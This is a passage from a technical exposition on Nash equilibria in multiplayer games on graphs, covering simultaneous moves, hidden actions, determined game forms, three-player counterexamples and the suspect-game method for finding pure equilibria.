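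The game has one player for each variable, plus a chooser. The token cycles through the clauses. At each clause, the chooser picks one of its parts, such as *x* or "not *y*", and the token visits a state that belongs to that variable's player before moving on to the next clause. If the chooser picked "not *y*", the player for *y* may send the token to a dead end instead. The chooser wins if the token never reaches a dead end. The player for *y* wins if the chooser picks plain *y* only finitely often.

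If the chooser picks plain *y* infinitely often and "not *y*" at least once, the player for *y* loses but could have won by using the dead end. So in an equilibrium where the chooser wins, the chooser never does this for any variable. Every clause then holds if we set to true exactly those variables that the chooser picks in plain form infinitely often. Conversely, if some setting makes every clause hold, the chooser can always pick a part that is true under it, and no loser ever gets the chance to use the dead end.

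This argument needs a separate player for every variable. When only a few players' results are left unspecified, we can try every possible set of losers, and for co-Büchi objectives the whole problem can again be solved in polynomial time.

With Büchi objectives, visiting more states infinitely often can only add winners. We can therefore take a set of states in which the token can travel from any state to any other, and let it visit all of them infinitely often. Players with no target in the set lose, so we delete their winning regions from it, split what is left into smaller sets of the same kind, and repeat. Before we begin, we delete the targets of any player who has to lose. If a player who has to win has no target in a set, we discard that set. Once a set has nothing left to delete, there is a suitable equilibrium from every state that can reach it without passing through a loser's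 winning region. Ummels shows that the number of repetitions is at most the number of states.

The constrained problem can be harder for subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out empty threats, than for Nash equilibria. It is PSPACE-complete for reachability and safety objectives, according to Alluwaym and colleagues, but Brice proves that it remains NP-complete for co-Büchi and parity objectives.

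Adding random moves makes a much bigger difference. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) show in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a turn-based game with random moves has an equilibrium in which a particular player wins with probability 1. This holds even if the players may use only pure strategies, but the problem becomes decidable if they must use stationary strategies.

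### What the players have to remember

In the equilibria from step 4, players need memory to track how far along the agreed play they are, notice when somebody leaves it, and remember whom to punish. Ummels shows that a finite automaton can do all this. For parity objectives, the automaton's number of states grows in proportion to the number of players times the number of states in the game. The punishing strategies can be stationary.

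*A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that has no Nash equilibrium when players' strategies can't use memory. The game has seven positions, three of which are the end positions *a1*, *a2* and *a3*.

| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *s* (start) | player 1 | *p*, *r* |
| *p* | player 2 | *a1*, *q* |
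| *q* | player 2 | *a2*, *r* |
| *r* | player 3 | *a3*, *q* |

The token can also go back and forth between *q* and *r* forever, which counts as a fourth outcome, the cycle. The players rank the outcomes instead of just winning or losing:

- Player 1 likes *a2* and the cycle more than *a1*, and *a1* more than *a3*.
- Player 2 likes *a3* best, then *a1*, then *a2*, then the cycle.
- Player 3 likes *a1* and the cycle more than *a3*, and *a3* more than *a2*.

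If all three use pure stationary strategies, someone can always do better:

- If the result is the cycle, player 2 would rather move from *q* to *a2*.
- If the result is *a2*, the token reached *q* from *p* or from *r*. If it came from *p*, player 2 would rather have moved to *a1*. If it came from *r*, player 3 would rather have moved to *a3*.
- If the result is *a3* and player 2 plans to move from *q* to *r*, player 3 would rather move to *q* and start the cycle. If player 2 plans to move from *q* to *a2*, the token must have come to *r* straight from *s*, and player 1 would rather have moved to *p*, which leads to *a1* or *a2*.
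- If the result is *a1* and player 3 plans to move from *r* to *q*, player 1 would rather move to *r*, which leads to *a2* or the cycle. If player 3 plans to move to *a3*, player 2 would rather go through *q* to *r* and end there.

One bit of memory is enough to fix this. Suppose player 1 moves to *p* and player 2 moves to *a1*. If the token arrives at *r* straight from *s*, player 1 has deviated, and player 3 moves to *a3*, which player 1 likes least. If it arrives from *q*, player 2 has deviated, and player 3 sends it back to *q* every time. This leaves player 2 with *a2* or the cycle, both worse for player 2 than *a1*. A stationary strategy has to act the same way at *r* in both cases, so it can punish only one of the deviators.

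Randomising does not replace memory in the game Boros and colleagues study. They prove that the game still has no equilibrium if the players may randomise separately at each position, either at every visit or once before the game begins. They also note that a two-player game of this kind always has a pure stationary equilibrium.

When players only win or lose, randomising helps much more. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that if every player has a reachability, safety, Büchi or co-Büchi objective, in any mixture, a stationary randomised equilibrium that is also subgame-perfect always exists and can be found in polynomial time. The result also covers Muller objectives where each winning set of recurring states either stays winning whenever states are added or stays winning whenever states are removed. The repair objective in the report's list of objectives is an example, because a set that contains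 a repair stays winning when states are added and a set with only normal running stays winning when states are removed.

The algorithm starts from a part of the graph that the token can't leave and where it can get from any state to any other. If all players move at random, the token visits every state in that part infinitely often with probability 1. Players who want to reach a state there therefore win, and those with no target there can't win there. For players who want to keep the token within certain states, random opponents are the worst possible, so if one of these players can win by choosing their own moves, those moves win against any opponents. The algorithm fixes such moves and continues with the smaller part that results.

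Once the algorithm has settled a part of the graph, it works backwards. A player who can move to a settled state where they win does so. The algorithm deletes a player's moves to settled states where that player loses, unless no other move is left. Deleting moves can create new parts that the token can't leave, which the algorithm then settles in the same way.

Alluwaym and colleagues also show that players sometimes need to randomise. In their example, six players stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Three alternate players each want the token to leave their neighbourhood (themselves and the two players beside them), and the other three each want it to stay in theirs. Suppose the three who want it to leave always pass clockwise. The others do best to pass it straight back, so the token moves between the same two players forever. But then each of the first three would do better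 to pass the other way. No choice of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium from all six starting points. Pure stationary strategies are enough for any mixture of reachability and safety objectives if the token never leaves targets and forbidden states once it arrives there, as in the *v0* game.

These guarantees no longer hold when the game includes chance moves. Hansen and Raskin's game, in which the players only want to stay inside a safe set, has no stationary equilibrium.

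More complicated Muller objectives can also rule out stationary equilibria, even without chance. In another game from Alluwaym and colleagues, the token moves back and forth between two players forever. Player 1 sends it through *a* or *b*, and player 2 returns it through *c* or *d*. If each player sticks to one choice, player 1 wins with *a* and *c* or with *b* and *d*, and player 2 wins with the other two pairs. Any player who keeps using both choices loses.

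Suppose both players use stationary strategies. If both strategies are pure, the loser could switch to their other choice and win. If exactly one player randomises, that player loses but could win with one of the two pure choices. If both randomise, either could win by always making the same choice. So there is no equilibrium in stationary strategies, although there is one with memory. The players take turns, but a stationary strategy can't react to the opponent's earlier moves, so choosing one is like playing matching pennies.

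## Where the turn-based method fails when players move at once

The turn-based method accepts a play as an equilibrium outcome if no loser ever enters their own winning region. In a game with simultaneous moves, the same test still accepts every equilibrium outcome, but it also accepts plays that no equilibrium produces. This happens for three separate reasons, and correcting one does not correct the others.

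### The loser effectively moves second

In matching pennies, neither player has a winning strategy from *start*, so *start* is in neither player's winning region. On the play that ends in *same*, player 2 loses without entering their winning region, which contains only *different*, so the test accepts this play. It accepts the play that ends in *different* for the same reason. But in both cases the loser would have won by picking the other number.

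In a turn-based game, determinacy implies that if player 2 cannot force a win, player 1 can force player 2 to lose. This inference fails in matching pennies because the game is not determined.

It is also easier for a player to find a profitable deviation than to force a win. To check for an equilibrium, we fix the other players' strategies and let one player look for a better one. If the others use pure strategies, this player can work out what they will do in every round, which is as good as seeing their actions before choosing. The test should therefore use the loser's second-mover region, the states from which the loser can win by choosing after the others. If a play enters that region, the loser has a winning reply to whatever strategies the others are using. From a state outside it, the others have a single joint strategy that beats everything the loser might do.

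*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) computes these regions with the turn-based games described earlier, using one game per player. It calls the states outside a player's second-mover region that player's "punishment region".

In matching pennies, *start* lies in both players' second-mover regions, so both plays fail the corrected test. The game has no pure equilibrium because of this overlap. Any player whose second-mover region contains the starting state must win in every pure equilibrium from that state, but two players with opposite objectives cannot both win the same play. There is no pure equilibrium from *s1* or *s2* in the earlier four-state game for the same reason.

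Turn-based games avoid this problem because a player's second-mover region is the same as their winning region. If several players each have a winning strategy, they can all use them at once and all win. Strategies that rely on seeing the other player's move first can't always be combined this way, because two players can't both move second.

An overlap is not a problem if the players can win together. For example, *start* would still lie in both second-mover regions if both players in matching pennies wanted the token to reach *same*, but they could both pick 0 and win.

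*Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) gives an example in which two players each choose one of two tasks, and players who complete a task together share its payoff. Player 1 has all the resources for either task. Player 2 lacks one resource that both tasks need, so player 2 earns something only by joining player 1. Player 1 would rather work alone, so whichever tasks they choose, one of them would benefit from switching.

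### The joint action has to hold back every loser

Suppose the test now requires the play to stay outside each loser's second-mover region. In a turn-based game, this would be enough. At a state outside the region, if it is the loser's turn, all their moves stay outside it. If it is another player's turn, the loser cannot deviate.

With simultaneous moves, a state lies outside a loser's region if the other players have *some* joint action that keeps the loser out, but the play may need a different joint action. In the next game, A and B each choose 0 or 1 at a state called *fork*, and a third player, C, has no choice. The token stays forever in whichever state it reaches next. A and B both win at *both*, only C wins at *third*, and nobody wins at *none*.

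| At *fork* | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays 0 | *third* | *none* |
| A plays 1 | *both* | *third* |

B can keep the token away from *both* by playing 1, whatever A does, so *fork* lies outside A's second-mover region. A can do the same to B by playing 0, so *fork* lies outside B's region too. The play from *fork* to *third* therefore passes the test.

But only two joint actions lead to *third*. If A and B both play 0, A can switch to 1 and win at *both*. If they both play 1, B can switch to 0 and win at *both*. So C never wins in a pure equilibrium, although the test suggests that C can. The only joint action where A and B lose and neither can win by switching alone is 0 for A and 1 for B. This is an equilibrium, but it leads to *none*, where everybody loses.

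To repair the test, we have to look at joint actions as well as states. Let *L* be the set of losers and Sᵢ the second-mover region of player *i*. A joint action *a* at a state *s* is secure if

Tab(*s*, (*a*₋ᵢ, *b*)) ∉ Sᵢ for every player *i* in *L* and every action *b* that *i* has at *s*,

where Tab is the transition table and (*a*₋ᵢ, *b*) is the joint action in which *i* plays *b* and everyone else keeps to *a*. The corrected test looks for a play on which exactly the players in *L* lose and a secure joint action leads from each state to the next.

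In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), Ummels and Wojtczak use this idea for games in which a player's payoff is the long-run average of their rewards. They draw an arrow from one state to another only if a secure joint action leads there, and then look for a suitable path along the arrows. Because these payoffs are numbers, "secure" means that no player who deviates could get more than a chosen bound, which must not exceed what the agreed play gives that player. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) defines security for average payoffs in a similar way.

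With two players, every state outside both regions has a secure joint action, which combines the action A uses to hold back B with the action B uses to hold back A. As *fork* shows, this joint action may lead to the wrong state. With three players, there may be no secure joint action, because C might have to play 0 to hold back A and 1 to hold back B.

### The others may not know whom to punish

The test is now correct if the players can see each other's actions. If they see only the states, it still accepts too many plays, as in the following game with five states.

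| State | Who chooses | What happens next | Who wins if the token ends here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s* | A and B each pick 0 or 1 | *m* if the picks are equal, *d* if they differ | |
| *d* | C | C moves the token to *x* or *y* | |
| *m* | nobody | the token stays | C |
| *x* | nobody | the token stays | A |
| *y* | nobody | the token stays | B |

C wants A and B to pick the same number, but A and B both lose if they do. Suppose they agree to pick 0. A's second-mover region contains only *x*, because C can move from *d* to *y*. B's region contains only *y*, because C can move from *d* to *x*. If A or B deviates, the token goes to *d*, which lies outside both regions. So the joint action is secure, and the test accepts the play from *s* to *m*.

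C's strategy has to say where to move from *d*, and C has seen only that the token went from *s* to *d*. C has two options:

| C's plan at *d* | If A deviates at *s* | If B deviates at *s* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move to *x* | A wins | B loses |
| move to *y* | A loses | B wins |

Whichever plan C has, either A or B can deviate and win. The same is true if A and B agree on 1, so no pure equilibrium ends in *m*. One pure equilibrium ends in *x*, with A picking 0, B picking 1 and C always moving to *x*. If B switched, the token would go to *m* and B would still lose. If C switched, the token would go to *y* and C would still lose. By the same reasoning, another equilibrium ends in *y*.

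Bouyer's *Games on Graphs with a Public Signal Monitoring* divides the search for an equilibrium into three tasks: finding a good play, detecting deviations and identifying who made them, and punishing the deviator. In this game, C notices the deviation immediately, because the token should not be at *d*, and C could punish either player. But C can't tell which of them deviated, and punishing one rewards the other.

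Bouyer and colleagues make this precise by defining suspects. A player is a suspect if they could have sent the token to the state it actually reached by changing only their own action in the planned joint action. At *d*, A and B are suspects, but C is not, because C had only one action at *s*. If the players can't see each other's actions, the punishment has to be a single strategy that works against every suspect who loses on the agreed play.

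C doesn't always need to know who deviated, because the innocent players can help. Suppose B could veto a move to *x* while C is choosing, which would send the token to a new state where nobody wins. C could then plan to move to *x* and B could plan to veto it. If A deviated at *s*, B follows the plan and vetoes, so A doesn't win. If B deviated, the token can't reach *y*, whether or not B vetoes. There is now an equilibrium that ends in *m*, even though C still can't tell A's deviation from B's.

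One of Bouyer's examples relies on the same kind of help. After each round, its three players see only a yellow or green signal, and they remember their own actions. When a green signal reveals a deviation, player 2 knows that player 1 or player 3 deviated, but not which one. The two deviations lead to different states, but player 2 can't tell them apart and so has to act the same way in both. Players 1 and 3 each know whether they deviated, so the innocent one knows who did and can adjust the punishment.

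Hidden actions can also leave a game with no pure equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues show how an extra round of matching pennies can turn the question "Is there an equilibrium in which this player does well enough?" into "Is there an equilibrium?" We can adapt their construction here by adding a player D and a new starting state, where C and D each pick 0 or 1. If the picks are equal, the token goes to a new state and stays there, and C wins. If they differ, the token goes to *s*, and D wins whatever happens afterwards.

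No equilibrium ends in the new state, because D would switch and win. If the token goes to *s* and C later loses, C would have done better by switching to reach the new state. A pure equilibrium would therefore have to pass through *s* and end in *m*. As long as the actions stay hidden, A or B can always gain by deviating from such a play, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

### What changes when players can see the actions

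Suppose C can see what A and B picked. A and B both plan to pick 0, and C plans to move to *y* if A picked 1 and to *x* if B picked 1. If either A or B deviates, that player loses, so there is an equilibrium that ends in *m*. The larger game with D also has an equilibrium, in which C and D pick different numbers and then everyone follows this plan.

Seeing past actions doesn't help in matching pennies. Each player learns the other's pick only after the token has reached *same* or *different*, when it is too late to respond. Player 2 would need to see player 1's pick before choosing. At *fork*, too, the round that lets A or B escape is the last one in which anybody has a choice. In general, the second-mover regions are the same whether or not players can see past actions, so seeing those actions can't remove an overlap.

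Information about a deviation also has to arrive in time. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (2019) points out that if a method reveals the deviator only gradually, then by the time the others know who it was, the token may be in a part of the graph where they can no longer punish anyone. C has to move as soon as the token reaches *d*, so finding out one round later would be too late.

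Researchers disagree about whether to let strategies depend on past actions. Ummels and Wojtczak, unlike Bouyer and colleagues, allow this in their work on average payoffs and note that it is common in game theory.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* gives an argument for visible actions. Two systems that respond identically to joint actions should have the same equilibria, but they may not if strategies depend only on states. In the game with *m* and *d*, we could replace *d* with two copies, one for when A picked 0 and B picked 1 and one for the reverse, and give C the same two moves at each. The new game responds to joint actions as the old one did. But C can now tell from the state who deviated, so the new game has an equilibrium that ends in *m* and the old one doesn't.

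This is a good reason to be careful about which states a model contains, but it doesn't show that the players in a real system can see each other's actions. If C is a device that can't distinguish the two cases, the game with a single *d* is the right model, and splitting *d* gives C information the device doesn't have.

### Why taking turns leaves one suspect

In a turn-based game, only the player who moves at a state can deviate from the agreed play there. Bouyer and colleagues point out that the suspects are therefore all the players until someone deviates, and a single player afterwards.

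In the earlier game, C could not identify the deviator, but it can if A and B take turns. A picks first, and the token moves to *picked 0* or *picked 1*. Then B picks, and the token moves to *m* or *d* as before. C still sees only the states, not the actions, and has to choose between *x* and *y* at *d*. Suppose A and B agree to pick 0. If the token reaches *d* through *picked 1*, A has broken the agreement, and C moves to *y*. If it reaches *d* through *picked 0*, B has broken it, and C moves to *x*. Neither A nor B can gain by deviating, so the game has an equilibrium that ends in *m*.

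## Test whether the simultaneous choices do any harm

Many simultaneous choices are harmless, even at states where both players have a real choice. In two-player games, we can find the transition tables that might leave neither player able to force a win by testing each table on its own, without knowing the objectives.

### Determined tables

Suppose A picks the row of a table and B picks the column, and the cell they select gives the next state. The table is determined if, however these states are divided into wins for A and wins for B, some row contains only wins for A or some column contains only wins for B. Game theorists call a table without payoffs a game form, and many say "tight" instead of "determined".

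Here is a table with three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | *x* | *x* | *z* |
| Row 2 | *x* | *y* | *y* |
| Row 3 | *z* | *y* | *z* |

Three outcomes can be split in eight ways. In two of them one player wins everywhere, so only six need checking.

| A wins at | Who can force a win | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | B | column 3 |
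| *y* | B | column 1 |
| *z* | B | column 2 |
| *x*, *y* | A | row 2 |
| *x*, *z* | A | row 1 |
| *y*, *z* | A | row 3 |

The table passes every check, so it is determined. Matching pennies fails because, if A wins at *same* and B at *different*, every row and every column contains both outcomes, so neither player can guarantee a win.

Swapping just two entries of the 3 by 3 table, the *y* in the middle and the *z* in the bottom right corner, makes it fail when A wins only at *z*, because every column then contains a *z* but no row consists only of *z*.

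A determined table in which both players have a choice must also repeat some outcome, as Gurvich and Naumova (2022) note in *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*. The table for the wireless channel's first slot is therefore not determined, because the four combinations of transmitting and waiting lead to four different states. The game still has equilibria, because both users can succeed.

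The number of splits doubles with each extra outcome, so checking them all is practical only for small tables. A faster method takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows a little faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Nobody has found a polynomial-time test. Bordais and colleagues show that one exists if and only if monotone dualization, a problem about logical formulas, has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is a well-known open question. Showing that a table fails is easy once somebody has found a bad split.

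### When every table is determined

Backward computation adds a state to A's winning region if some row of its table has only good entries for A, and to A's second-mover region if every column has at least one good entry for A. These tests are equivalent in a determined table. If every column has a good entry for A, no column is entirely good for B, so some row must be entirely good for A. If every table is determined, the two computations add the same states in every round, so seeing the opponent's action first gives A no advantage in a reachability game.

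Bordais and colleagues prove that if every table in a two-player game is determined, then for every Borel objective, not just reachability, one of the players has a pure winning strategy.

The proof lets A move first at every state. By Martin's theorem, either A or B has a winning strategy in the resulting turn-based game. If A has one, it also wins the original game, as in the earlier construction. If B has one, it may depend on A's row, which B can't see before choosing in the original game.

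Suppose the token is at a state with the 3 by 3 table, and B's strategy sends it to *x* if A plays row 1 or row 2, and to *y* if A plays row 3. Every row then contains *x* or *y*. Because the table is determined, every entry in some column must be *x* or *y*. That is column 2, and B can play it without seeing A's row.

If A picks row 2, the new strategy sends the token to *y* instead of *x*. B then continues as if A had picked row 3, which would have led to *y* under the old strategy. Every play under the new strategy therefore visits the same states as some play under the old one, so B wins it. If the old strategy was stationary, the new one is too, because the choice of column depends only on the state. So in games with parity objectives and determined tables, the winner needs no memory.

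In matching pennies this step fails, because neither column consists of *different* alone.

The same proof works one state at a time. If the table at a state is determined, we can let the players take turns there without changing who can force a win anywhere in the game, even if the tables at other states are not determined. In the earlier four-state game, the table at *s1* is determined and the one at *s2* is not. Neither player can force a win from *s1*, but only because the token may go on to *s2*. If B had to move first at *s2*, A could force a win from both states, even with simultaneous choices at *s1*.

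A single failing table can make a game undetermined. Take a split of the table's outcomes between A and B for which no row and no column works, and let each player win every play that continues from their own outcomes. Neither player then has a winning strategy. Bordais and colleagues show that every failing table gives an undetermined game in this way for any Borel objective, except the two trivial ones that A always or never meets. Failing the test doesn't prove that a particular game is undetermined, though. For instance, the game is determined if A can force a win from every state in the table.

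### Tables that are not turn-taking in disguise

Any short turn-based game can be written as a table, with a row for each plan of A and a column for each plan of B, and the result is always determined. The reverse is not true. Bordais and colleagues give this example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Row 2 | *y* | *x* | *z* |
| Row 3 | *z* | *z* | *z* |

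Either player can force *z* by choosing the third action, so whoever wins at *z* can force a win. The table is therefore determined, even though its top left corner is matching pennies.

No turn-based game gives the players the same options as the table. If one did, we could remove every branch that can only end in *z*, leaving a game with only the outcomes *x* and *y*. Since that game is turn-based, either B could force *x* or A could force *y*. By following the same plan in the full game, B could guarantee a result in {*x*, *z*} with *x* still possible, or A could guarantee one in {*y*, *z*} with *y* still possible. But every row and column of the table contains either *z* alone or all three outcomes, so neither player can do this.

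The difference also affects how players might find an equilibrium. Suppose A values *x* at 1, *z* at 1/2 and *y* at 0, and B wants the opposite. The only pure equilibrium is row 3 with column 3. If the players start anywhere else and take turns switching to a better choice, they never reach it. In a finite turn-based game on a tree, some sequence of such improvements always leads to an equilibrium.

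Determined tables also come up in practice. A whole parity game can act as a table if its outcome is the number that decides the winner. *Concurrent two-player antagonistic games on graphs* (Bordais, 2023) also applies determined tables to discrete-bidding games, where the players bid for the right to move.

### From forced wins to equilibria

So far, one player's win has been the other's loss. Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1975 that a single two-player table is determined if and only if it has a pure equilibrium for all possible payoffs, including those where the players' interests overlap. Jack Edmonds and Delbert Fulkerson had already proved the equivalence for opposite payoffs in 1970.

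If a table is not determined, its outcomes can be split between two players with opposite goals so that no equilibrium exists. *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) gives a short proof of the converse, that a determined table has an equilibrium whatever the two players prefer. The proof also gives a way to find one.

In their method, A plays as safely as possible. To compare two rows, A looks for the worst outcome that appears in only one of them and prefers the row without it. Suppose that in the first 3 by 3 table A likes *x* best, then *y*, then *z*, while B likes *y* best, then *x*, then *z*. Only row 2 avoids *z*, so A picks it. B can then get *y*, its favorite, from column 2 or 3. If B picks column 2, A will switch to row 1 and get *x*. Column 3 contains nothing that A likes better than *y*, so row 2 and column 3 form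 an equilibrium.

B always has a suitable column if the table is determined. Let *m* be B's favourite outcome in A's safest row. Let *X* contain every outcome A likes better than *m*, and every outcome in the safest row that A likes less than *m*. No row lies entirely inside *X*, because such a row would be safer than the safest row. Since the table is determined, some column therefore lies entirely outside *X*. This column contains nothing A likes better than *m*, and the only outcome it shares with A's safest row is *m*.

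If B plays safe instead, B picks column 2, and A answers with row 1 and gets *x*. In this example, each player does better when the other plays safe. If both play safe, the outcome is row 2 and column 2, which is not an equilibrium.

Le Roux's theorem derives equilibria from forced wins, which extends this from single tables to whole games. With *n* possible outcomes, his method has to determine who can force a win at most *n* times, and then needs two winning strategies. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) covers the same step using two proof-checking programs.

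Now let two players have any Borel objectives, and suppose every table is determined. A play has one of four outcomes: both win, only A wins, only B wins, or neither wins. However we relabel these outcomes as wins for A or for B, A's new objective is still Borel, so one player can force a win. By Le Roux's theorem, the original game has a pure equilibrium from every state.

Bordais and colleagues do not state this as a theorem. Their 2021 proofs all concern opposite objectives. In their closing section they write that most extensions to other preferences follow automatically from combining their results with Le Roux's theorem, and they promise the details in a journal version. Bordais's thesis does not provide them, since it is also about opposite objectives. Bordais's publication list, which runs to early 2024, contains no journal version, and the later papers on it with Bouyer and Le Roux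 are mostly about when players have optimal strategies. The argument for two players is short enough to check by hand, but it does not extend to three.

### Three players

With three players, we can merge two of them into one and test the resulting table against the third. A three-player table is tight if it passes this test for all three ways of merging two players, but it may still have no pure equilibrium. Boros and colleagues credit the first example with only two actions per player, the smallest possible size, to Andrew Volgin, who found it in 2012 as a high-school student. Here is a table of that size, with each player choosing 0 or 1.

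| | 2 plays 0, 3 plays 0 | 2 plays 1, 3 plays 0 | 2 plays 0, 3 plays 1 | 2 plays 1, 3 plays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays 0 | *a* | *a* | *c* | *d* |
| Player 1 plays 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *b* |

The next table lists the smallest sets of outcomes that each player, and each pair, can force.

| Player | Alone, this player can force | The other two can force |
| --- | --- | --- |
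| 1 | {*a*, *c*, *d*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*}, {*c*} or {*b*, *d*} |
| 2 | {*a*, *c*} or {*a*, *b*, *d*} | {*a*}, {*b*, *c*} or {*c*, *d*} |
| 3 | {*a*, *b*} or {*b*, *c*, *d*} | {*b*}, {*a*, *c*} or {*a*, *d*} |

For example, if player 1 wins at *a*, *c* and at least one of the other two outcomes, player 1 can force a win. Otherwise, players 2 and 3 can stop player 1. The other two rows work the same way, so the table is tight.

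Now suppose player 1 likes *d* more than *b* and *b* more than *a*. Player 2 likes *a* more than *b*, and both *b* and *d* more than *c*. Player 3 likes *c* more than *a* and *a* more than *d*. Somebody always wants to switch:

- If the result is *c*, player 2 switches to 1 and gets *b* or *d*.
- If the result is *d*, player 3 switches to 0 and gets *a*.
- If the result is *a*, player 3 switches and gets *c* if player 2 played 0. If player 2 played 1, player 1 switches and gets *b*.
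- If the result is *b*, player 2 switches and gets *a* if player 3 played 0. If player 3 played 1, player 1 switches and gets *d*.

Turn-based games can also give tight tables without equilibria if the players must fix stationary strategies in advance. The earlier seven-position game with end positions *a1*, *a2* and *a3* is an example. *A counterexample to conjecture "Catch 22"* (2024) describes such games as sparse.

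A three-player table also does not have to be tight to have an equilibrium for all payoffs. Gurvich claimed in 1975 that tightness was necessary, but Vladimir Danilov found a counterexample in 1987.

The small example depends on players who rank several outcomes. Le Roux has a larger one in which exactly one player wins and the other two lose. Each player has six actions, in two groups of three. The groups that the players choose from determine which two of them decide the winner. Whatever one of these two does, the other can make any of the three players win without changing groups. At least one of the two loses and can win by switching actions, so there is no pure equilibrium.

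The table is nevertheless tight, because any two players can choose groups that put them in charge whatever the third does, and then pick the winner. Suppose we put this table at the start of a graph game and give each player an end state to reach. Any two players can then keep the third from reaching theirs, but no joint action keeps both losers from winning by changing their own choice.

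## Search for a pure equilibrium with the suspect game

Testing tables one at a time is inconclusive if a table fails the test or there are more than two players. In those cases, finding a pure equilibrium or showing that none exists requires a search. The search must allow for a deviator who responds to what the others are doing, and it must find joint actions that stop every loser from winning by deviating and ways to punish a deviation even when the others don't know who deviated.

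Bouyer and colleagues search for a pure equilibrium by replacing the game, however many players it has, with a turn-based game between two new players, Eve and Adam, which they call the suspect game. Eve claims that a certain play is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam tries to prove her wrong. In each round, Eve proposes a joint action for the original players, and Adam sees it and picks the next state. He obeys Eve if he picks the state her joint action leads to. If he picks another one, he is accusing somebody of deviating, and only the players who could have sent the token there on their own remain suspects. Eve has to make sure that none of the suspects profits.

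### The rules

Suppose the players planned the joint action *a* at state *s*, and the token moved to *s′*. The suspects are

Susp((*s*, *s′*), *a*) = {players *i* : Tab(*s*, (*a*₋ᵢ, *b*)) = *s′* for some action *b* that *i* has at *s*}.

At *fork*, for example, A and B might both plan to play 0, which leads to *third*. If the token goes to *both* instead, only A is a suspect, and if it goes to *none*, only B is. If it goes to *third* as planned, everyone is a suspect, since each player could have caused this by sticking to the plan.

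Eve moves at positions (*s*, *P*), where *s* is the token's state and *P* is the current set of suspects. At the start, *P* contains all the players. When Eve proposes *a*, the game moves to Adam's position (*s*, *P*, *a*). Adam then picks *s′*, and the next position is

(*s′*, *P* ∩ Susp((*s*, *s′*), *a*)).

The set of suspects can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. Call this final set λ, and let *L* be the set of players who lose on the play Eve claims. Eve wins the suspect game when every player in both λ and *L* loses on the sequence of states that she and Adam produce. Players who win on the claimed play have nothing to gain, so they don't matter. If λ is empty, Eve wins, because no single player could have produced that sequence. The construction also covers players who rank plays instead of just winning or losing, in which case Eve needs every player in λ to do no better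 than on the claimed play.

Adam moves after Eve because he represents a deviator who knows the others' pure strategies. In matching pennies, Eve might claim that the play ending in *same* is an equilibrium outcome and propose that both players pick 0. Adam then picks *different*, where Player 2 is a suspect and wins, so Eve loses.

### A run with three players

In the earlier game with states *s*, *m*, *d*, *x* and *y*, C cannot tell which of A and B sent the token to *d*. Suppose Eve claims that an equilibrium ends in *m*, where A and B lose. She has to propose equal picks at *s*, say 0 and 0. Adam then picks *d*, which makes A and B the suspects, so the new position is (*d*, {A, B}). Eve now has to propose a move for C.

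| Eve proposes | Adam picks | Suspects left | Who wins there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C moves to *x* | *x* | A and B | A |
| C moves to *x* | *y* | nobody | B |
| C moves to *y* | *y* | A and B | B |
| C moves to *y* | *x* | nobody | A |

Adam wins from (*d*, {A, B}) by obeying, because one of the two suspects wins at whichever state Eve proposes. If he disobeyed, he would lose, because only C could have caused that move and C is no longer a suspect. If Eve proposes 1 and 1 at *s*, the game leads to the same position, so no pure equilibrium ends in *m*.

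Now suppose Eve claims that an equilibrium ends in *x*, where B and C lose. She proposes that A play 0, B play 1, and C then move to *x*. If Adam picks *m* at *s*, the suspects are A and B, and neither wins in *m*. If he picks *y* at *d*, only C is a suspect, and C loses in *y* too. Eve wins, so her claim is correct.

The suspect game also finds the equilibrium in which B helps by vetoing C's move to *x*. At (*d*, {A, B}), Eve proposes that C move to *x* and that B veto the move. The veto sends the token to a state where nobody wins. If Adam picks *x*, only B could have caused this, by not vetoing, and B loses at *x*. If he picks *y*, no suspects are left. Eve therefore wins from this position, and an equilibrium can end in *m*. She does not need to know whether B is innocent. Her proposal specifies what B should do if A deviated, and if B does not do it, A is no longer a suspect.

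### Why it finds exactly the equilibria

Bouyer and colleagues prove that a play π from *s* is the outcome of a pure equilibrium if and only if the suspect game has a play that starts with everyone under suspicion and meets three conditions:

1. The token goes through the same states as in π.
2. Adam always obeys.
3. At every point, Eve has a strategy that wins whatever Adam does from then on.

The proof relies on the fact that if Eve always proposes the moves a strategy profile prescribes, player *i* remains a suspect throughout a play exactly when *i* could have produced that play by changing only their own strategy.

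Suppose the profile is an equilibrium with outcome π. Eve proposes the moves the profile prescribes after each history. Any player who is still a suspect at the end could have produced the resulting play by deviating alone, so that play is no better for them than π, and Eve wins.

Conversely, suppose Eve has a way to play that meets the three conditions. The players can use it as a profile, because the states visited so far determine everything Eve has proposed and who the suspects are. If *i* deviates, *i* stays a suspect for the whole play. Eve wins that play, so *i* gains nothing. If a player changes action but the token still goes to the expected state, the other players don't notice and don't need to react, because only the states determine who wins.

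### The whole search

The theorem tells us how to recognise an equilibrium outcome. To find one, we can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a set *L* of losers.
2. Find all the positions from which Eve can win the suspect game for *L*.
3. Look for a play on which exactly the players in *L* lose, together with joint actions that produce it, such that every reply Adam could give leads to a position from which Eve wins.
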